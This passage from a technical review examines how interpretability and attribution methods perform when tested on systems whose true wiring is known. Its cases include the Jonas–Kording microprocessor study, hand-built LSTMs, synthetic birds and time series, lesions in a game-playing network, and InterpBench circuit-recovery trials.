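| The two parts of the decoder affect each other (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, because they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, because it does |

The false link may have arisen because the same instructions and the same clock drive both parts of the decoder. The missing link could be partly due to the program. If Pitfall's opening code seldom moves data from the accumulator to the registers, the recording would contain little sign of that connection, even though it exists on the chip. Jonas and Kording didn't calculate precision or recall, and comparing five large regions is a coarse test when the wiring of every transistor is available.

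Recordings from single transistors were also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and knew that none of them has a direct role in setting brightness. The dependence was in the recorded data, but it probably came from differences between stages of the game.

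While the microprocessor ran Space Invaders, its transistors did not switch independently, even though pairs of them were almost uncorrelated. A model that assumed independence predicted very poorly how many transistors in a group of 64 would switch at once.

Some results matched the chip's design. The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An earlier analysis of part of the wiring diagram had also picked out the transistors that store information between steps. None of these findings explains how the chip carries out an instruction.

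### Objections to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains, unlike the processor, are noisy and massively parallel and can reorganise after damage. They argue that most of these differences should make the processor easier to analyse. It has far fewer parts, only one physical type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter can record or change anything in it.

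A more serious objection is that a whole game is a poor behaviour to test. Even drawing one frame requires the chip to fetch instructions, decode them, do arithmetic and use memory, so you can't tell from a failure which of these went wrong. Jonas and Kording agree, and suggest lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Disabling a transistor in the adder would then stop addition but not, say, copying a value. They kept to whole games partly because neuroscientists can't isolate one computation in a brain like this.

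Lesioning single transistors is also a weak intervention because it can't detect redundancy. Testing every pair would take about 6.2 million lesions per game. Removing larger parts, such as the graphics chip, might show roughly where functions are located, but Jonas and Kording don't regard that as understanding either. Their standard is the explanation an engineering student learns, in which transistors make up gates, gates make up adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. A method can therefore correctly identify which parts matter and still fail by their standard.

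To address these problems, they suggest controlling exactly which code the processor is running when experimenters damage it. Better theories would also help, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. They also call for methods that search for structure at several levels or combine data from several processors. In the meantime, they recommend trying new methods on simulated processors first, because a simulated processor can supply unlimited data and how it works is already known.

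## Trials on neural networks with known wiring

Researchers know the wiring of a logic circuit they build, but when they train a neural network, they know only the training data. Suppose they train a network on records of the XOR example, where Y = A XOR B and C is a noisy copy of A. A and B determine the label, but the network may have learned B XOR C or a mixture of the two rules. If a method then correctly reports that the network uses C, researchers who check the report against Y = A XOR B will wrongly count it as a mistake.

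Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction and note that several earlier benchmarks for tabular data defined the right answer without looking at the model. For a small network with yes/no inputs, the remedy is to run every combination, which takes 16 runs in the XOR example. Researchers have several other ways to find out what a larger network uses:

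| Approach | How the researcher knows the wiring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights by hand | The weights carry out a procedure that the researcher chose | The network may not resemble a trained one |
| Compile a program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models (Tracr) | The researcher wrote the program | The same |
| Train a network to follow a given circuit (InterpBench) | The researcher specified the circuit | The network is simpler than a language model |
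| Train on data from which parts can be removed cleanly | The researcher removes each part and measures the effect | The answer depends on the kind of removal |

### Hand-built networks that read strings

In an early trial of the first approach, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory. They solved three tasks without error:

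- **Counting.** Does a string of a's and b's contain more a's than b's?
- **Subsequences.** Does a string contain an a followed at some point by a b, or likewise b then c, c then d, or d then c?
- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket should come next?

Hao built two networks for the subsequence task that give the same answer on every string. One keeps seven counters. The other simulates a finite-state machine, so its memory holds only the machine's current state and the latest symbol.

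Hao tested five attribution methods. Occlusion replaces a symbol's numerical code with zeros and measures the change in the output score. Saliency uses the slope of the output score with respect to the code, and gradient × input multiplies that slope by the code. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the layers to divide the output score among the inputs. The fifth method was Integrated Gradients.

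To compare them, Hao took 100 random strings that contained at least one of the four subsequences, deleted the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no subsequence remained. A good method should need few deletions. The table shows the average percentage of each string that had to go:

| Order of deletion | Counter network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
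| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the state-machine network, every method except occlusion did about as badly as random deletion. Saliency, gradient × input and relevance propagation gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol, so the test removed symbols from the end. Earlier symbols probably scored zero because a tiny change to their codes leaves the machine in the same state, which makes the gradient zero.

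Occlusion replaces a symbol with zeros, which returns the network to its starting state, as if the string began after that symbol. A symbol therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the rest of the string alone would produce a different answer from the full string.

Occlusion gives useful but not quite correct results. For example, the string "aacb" qualifies because an a comes before the b. Occluding the c leaves the network with only "b", so the answer changes and the c is wrongly credited. Occluding the first a leaves "acb", which still qualifies, so that a scores 0. On the counter network, both a's score 0, but there the reason is that either one is enough by itself.

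Occlusion gave different scores on two networks that agree on every string, because it replaces a symbol with a row of zeros, which does not represent any symbol. Deleting the symbol or replacing it with another letter would have given the same results for both networks, since the altered input would still be a string.

The gradient methods also gave every symbol a score of 0 on the bracket network, although relevance propagation found the matching bracket. They gave visibly different results for three versions of the counter network whose counter step sizes differed by less than 0.001. Hao's weights push many of the networks' internal values to their limits, where gradients vanish, so these failures may be less common in trained networks.

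### Removing parts from synthetic data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing does not create an off-distribution input. The true importance of a part is the drop in the trained model's output when that part disappears:

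importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The definition refers only to the model's behaviour, so it works even if the model is inaccurate or has learned the wrong rule.

They converted the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and the silhouettes' outlines into series of up to 1,251 values. They also made a table with three inputs that can take the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. There, the intervention lowers one input by a single step. The score in the next table measures how closely a method's distribution of importance overlaps with the true one, with 1 as a perfect match:

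| Data | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Outlines | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.01 (KernelSHAP) |
| Three-input table | 0.98 (plain gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a case, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups of inputs. KernelSHAP may have done badly on the outlines because it treated every point as a separate input.

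The gradient's near-perfect score on the table was almost guaranteed, because the true importance there is the effect of changing an input by 0.01, which is close to the slope multiplied by 0.01. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP measure a different effect, since they compare the case with one in which the inputs are 0. If the researchers had measured importance by setting an input to 0, the ranking might have changed.

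The ranking also depends on which score is used. LIME had the lowest overlap on the silhouettes but scored highest at telling relevant pixels from others (0.93, where chance is 0.5). It first divides an image into regions, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't show which part of the bird matters.

Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy. If a beak and a tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them leaves the bird identifiable, so a method that credited both would lose marks.

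### When two measures of success disagree

Researchers who don't know which inputs a network uses often judge an attribution method by perturbation. They alter the inputs the method ranks highest and check whether the network's confidence falls. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared this test with a known answer.

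They generated noisy series of 150 values and planted one pattern at a random position in each. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. The two classes differed either in the pattern's strength (1 or 2) or in its length (30 or 60 values), which made eight datasets. On each, they trained two kinds of network and applied the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They then scored every attribution in two ways:

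- **Location.** Do the highest-ranked values lie inside the planted pattern?
- **Perturbation.** Does the network lose more confidence when the researchers replace the highest-ranked values than when they replace the lowest-ranked ones?

The location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The perturbation score was higher for the other class in six of the eight. For example, when one network had to tell weak waves from strong ones, the location score for occlusion was 0.31 for weak waves and 0.68 for strong ones. With zeros as the replacement values, the perturbation score was 0.56 for weak waves and 0.23 for strong ones. Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

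Baer and colleagues conclude that perturbation tests don't reliably show whether an attribution has found the distinguishing pattern. But the location score may also be at fault, because the networks learned their own rules. A network might use only the edges to tell a level shift of 30 values from one of 60. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, an attribution that marked those edges would describe the network correctly but score badly on location. Either measure could therefore be wrong, and an experiment on trained networks can't show which if nobody has checked the networks' rules.

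### Simulations with an exact rule

Raskutti and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the methods the exact rule instead of a trained network. They simulated ten systems, each with six structured inputs and 12 pure-noise inputs, and ran every system seven times with 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. Methods that measure how much accuracy falls without an input still had to train models on the data. One such method, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), compares the error of a model trained on all the inputs with that of a model trained without one of them.

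The systems included most of the difficulties described in earlier sections:

| System | Methods that failed | Methods that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Each used input has an unused near-copy | Correlation credited the copies | Knockoffs gave the copies scores near 0, more clearly with more data |
| The rule squares its inputs | Correlation and the generalised covariance measure missed them | LOCO, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients found them |
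| The rule takes the XOR of pairs of inputs | Correlation and LOCO missed them | Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients found them |
| The rule averages pairs of near-copies | LOCO gave little importance to any used input | Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients credited both copies |

LOCO could in principle have detected the XOR pairs, but its models did not learn the interaction well enough. When the rule averages two near-copies, a model that loses one can use the other, so its error barely rises, and the used inputs scored no higher than the noise. The paper also mistakenly lists one copy in each of these pairs as causally irrelevant, although the rule uses both and setting either one shifts the output.

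Some of the successes are less impressive than they look, including the good results on XOR that Raskutti and colleagues report for partial dependence. This method sets one input to each of its values and averages the output over the other inputs. For an XOR with a fair partner, the average should not change. In a sample of 500 cases, however, the partner's positive and negative values don't balance exactly, so a used input gets a small accidental score, typically about 4% of the size of its effect in a single case. The noise inputs score exactly 0 because the rule ignores them. Raskutti and colleagues measured the share of total importance that went to irrelevant inputs, which is 0 here, so the result counts as perfect even when the used inputs' scores are tiny and accidental.

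In another system, six recorded inputs are noisy copies of hidden variables that drive the response. The prediction rule adds up the recorded copies, so it depends on them, but changing them would not change the response. A method that reports these inputs is therefore correct only about the prediction rule.

### Lesions in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared removing a network's components one at a time with removing them in groups. The network was small and played Space Invaders, and an evolutionary algorithm had chosen its connections. It received 12 numbers that summarised two frames of the game and chose among six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

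They first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Two input neurons seemed essential, and removing most of the others, including neuron 0, made little difference. But cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

Losing one connection can harm a network more than losing the whole neuron if the neuron uses that connection to inhibit itself. Without it, the neuron may keep sending a misleading signal, whereas a removed neuron sends nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the most critical effects to connections through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

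They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, and neuron 0 now ranked first. The two methods also disagreed about which neurons made the network play worse. Removing either neuron 4 or neuron −5 alone improved the score, but only neuron −4 had a notable negative Shapley value. For a few pairs, removing the second component restored performance lost by removing the first.

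Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. The trial shows that single lesions can miss a component with a large role, but it can't show that the Shapley ranking is correct. The researchers could read every connection but had no separate record of how important each neuron was. The single lesion also correctly showed that the otherwise intact network played about as well without neuron 0. Removing that neuron may have changed many individual moves without changing the average score, and comparing the chosen actions frame by frame would have shown whether it did.

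### Recovering a known circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of trials in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* to find out whether the usual test of a circuit shows which of two circuits of the same size is better. They used ten networks from InterpBench and four tasks in ordinary language models for which earlier researchers had identified circuits.

The usual test, faithfulness, replaces all the signals outside the circuit and measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match those of the full model. Geng and colleagues compared it with agreement, which is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts. To measure agreement, they always replaced the outside signals with values from other prompts (resampling). They call it misranking when the circuit with lower agreement scores higher on faithfulness.

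They made alternative circuits by swapping some of the known components for others. Among pairs of these alternatives, the misranking rate depended strongly on how they computed faithfulness:

| Replacement for outside signals | Misranked pairs, lowest to highest of the ten InterpBench networks | Median loss of agreement in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 0.7% to 16.3% | 0.5 percentage points |
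| Averages | 1.1% to 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Zeros | 8.4% to 70.2% | 13.7 |

With zeros as the replacement values, the known circuit could even score lower on faithfulness than an altered one. This happened in 72% of comparisons in one network, and the altered circuits that scored higher agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average.

The small losses under resampling are weaker evidence. The two measures use different prompts, and one compares probabilities while the other compares final answers, so some close pairs would switch order anyway. Agreement also relies on resampling, which favours faithfulness scores computed the same way.

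Geng and colleagues then ran four automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. EAP scores connections with attribution patching, the slope-based shortcut described earlier, and EAP-IG averages the slope over several points. Edge-SP trains a mask that selects connections. EAP was erratic. In one InterpBench network, its circuits agreed with the full model only 26% of the time on average, while those from EAP-IG agreed 100% of the time.

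EAP-IG's circuits matched or exceeded the known circuit's agreement in all ten networks. In one, the known circuit agreed 97.8% of the time and EAP-IG's circuits 100%. Agreement therefore can't identify the true wiring, because other circuits can score higher than the true one. Measuring how much of the wiring a method recovers requires comparing its connections with the known ones, using precision and recall as in the gene-network trials.

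Geng and colleagues suggest that misranking occurs because replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions in which it operates. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 choices of which signals to restore for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one choice made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals reverses a ranking for unrelated reasons.

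### Several circuits for one behaviour

If several circuits can produce the same behaviour, comparing a method's answer with a single known circuit may be too strict. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times.

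The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models handle them differently. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with the same kind of word gave different circuits.

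Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The network had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that six networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests then found differences in both the circuits' connections and their behaviour. This makes the negative result for the language models more convincing, although the tests could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than one to three percentage points.

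They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, as many studies do, can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Geng and colleagues included all outgoing connections in the InterpBench reference circuits because the benchmark keeps or removes whole components. These circuits therefore show which components matter but give less information about individual connections.

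### Comparing entropy tests and interventions on one network

None of these trials runs an entropy test and an intervention on the same network with known wiring. Raskutti and colleagues compared tests on records with interventions on a known rule, but they did not estimate mutual information or use a trained network in those simulations. Venkatesh and colleagues measured information flow and the effects of pruning, but in networks that had learned their own wiring.

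A direct comparison would need the following:

- **A verified network.** It should have inputs that matter alone, inputs that matter only in combination, redundant inputs, unused near-copies and noise. With 20 yes/no inputs, running all 1,048,576 combinations would show exactly which ones a small network uses. Training rarely makes a weight exactly 0, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a change in the output counts as none, or set the weights by hand.
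- **Equal budgets.** If the entropy test gets 1,000 records, the interventions should get 1,000 runs.
- **Two sets of records.** In one, the inputs should correlate as usual, and in the other the researchers should draw them independently. If the entropy test does well only on the second set, its weakness lies in the records and not in the measure.
- **Separate scores for each kind of input.** An average could hide a method that finds every simple input and misses every XOR.
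- **A repeat with one input hidden.** This would show how each method behaves when the records are incomplete.

Whether records or interventions are more informative could depend on the number of inputs. Among 1,000 records of ten fair, independent bits, about 490 pairs differ only in a given input, though many of them repeat the same combinations. Using 1,000 runs to toggle one input at a time, with two runs per pair, gives only 50 pairs per input, so the records may be more informative. With 20 inputs, the records contain on average only about half a pair per input, while toggling still gives 25. The trial should therefore include networks of both sizes. Researchers could then study components inside a network by comparing recorded activations with ablations of single components and of groups, using at least two replacement values.
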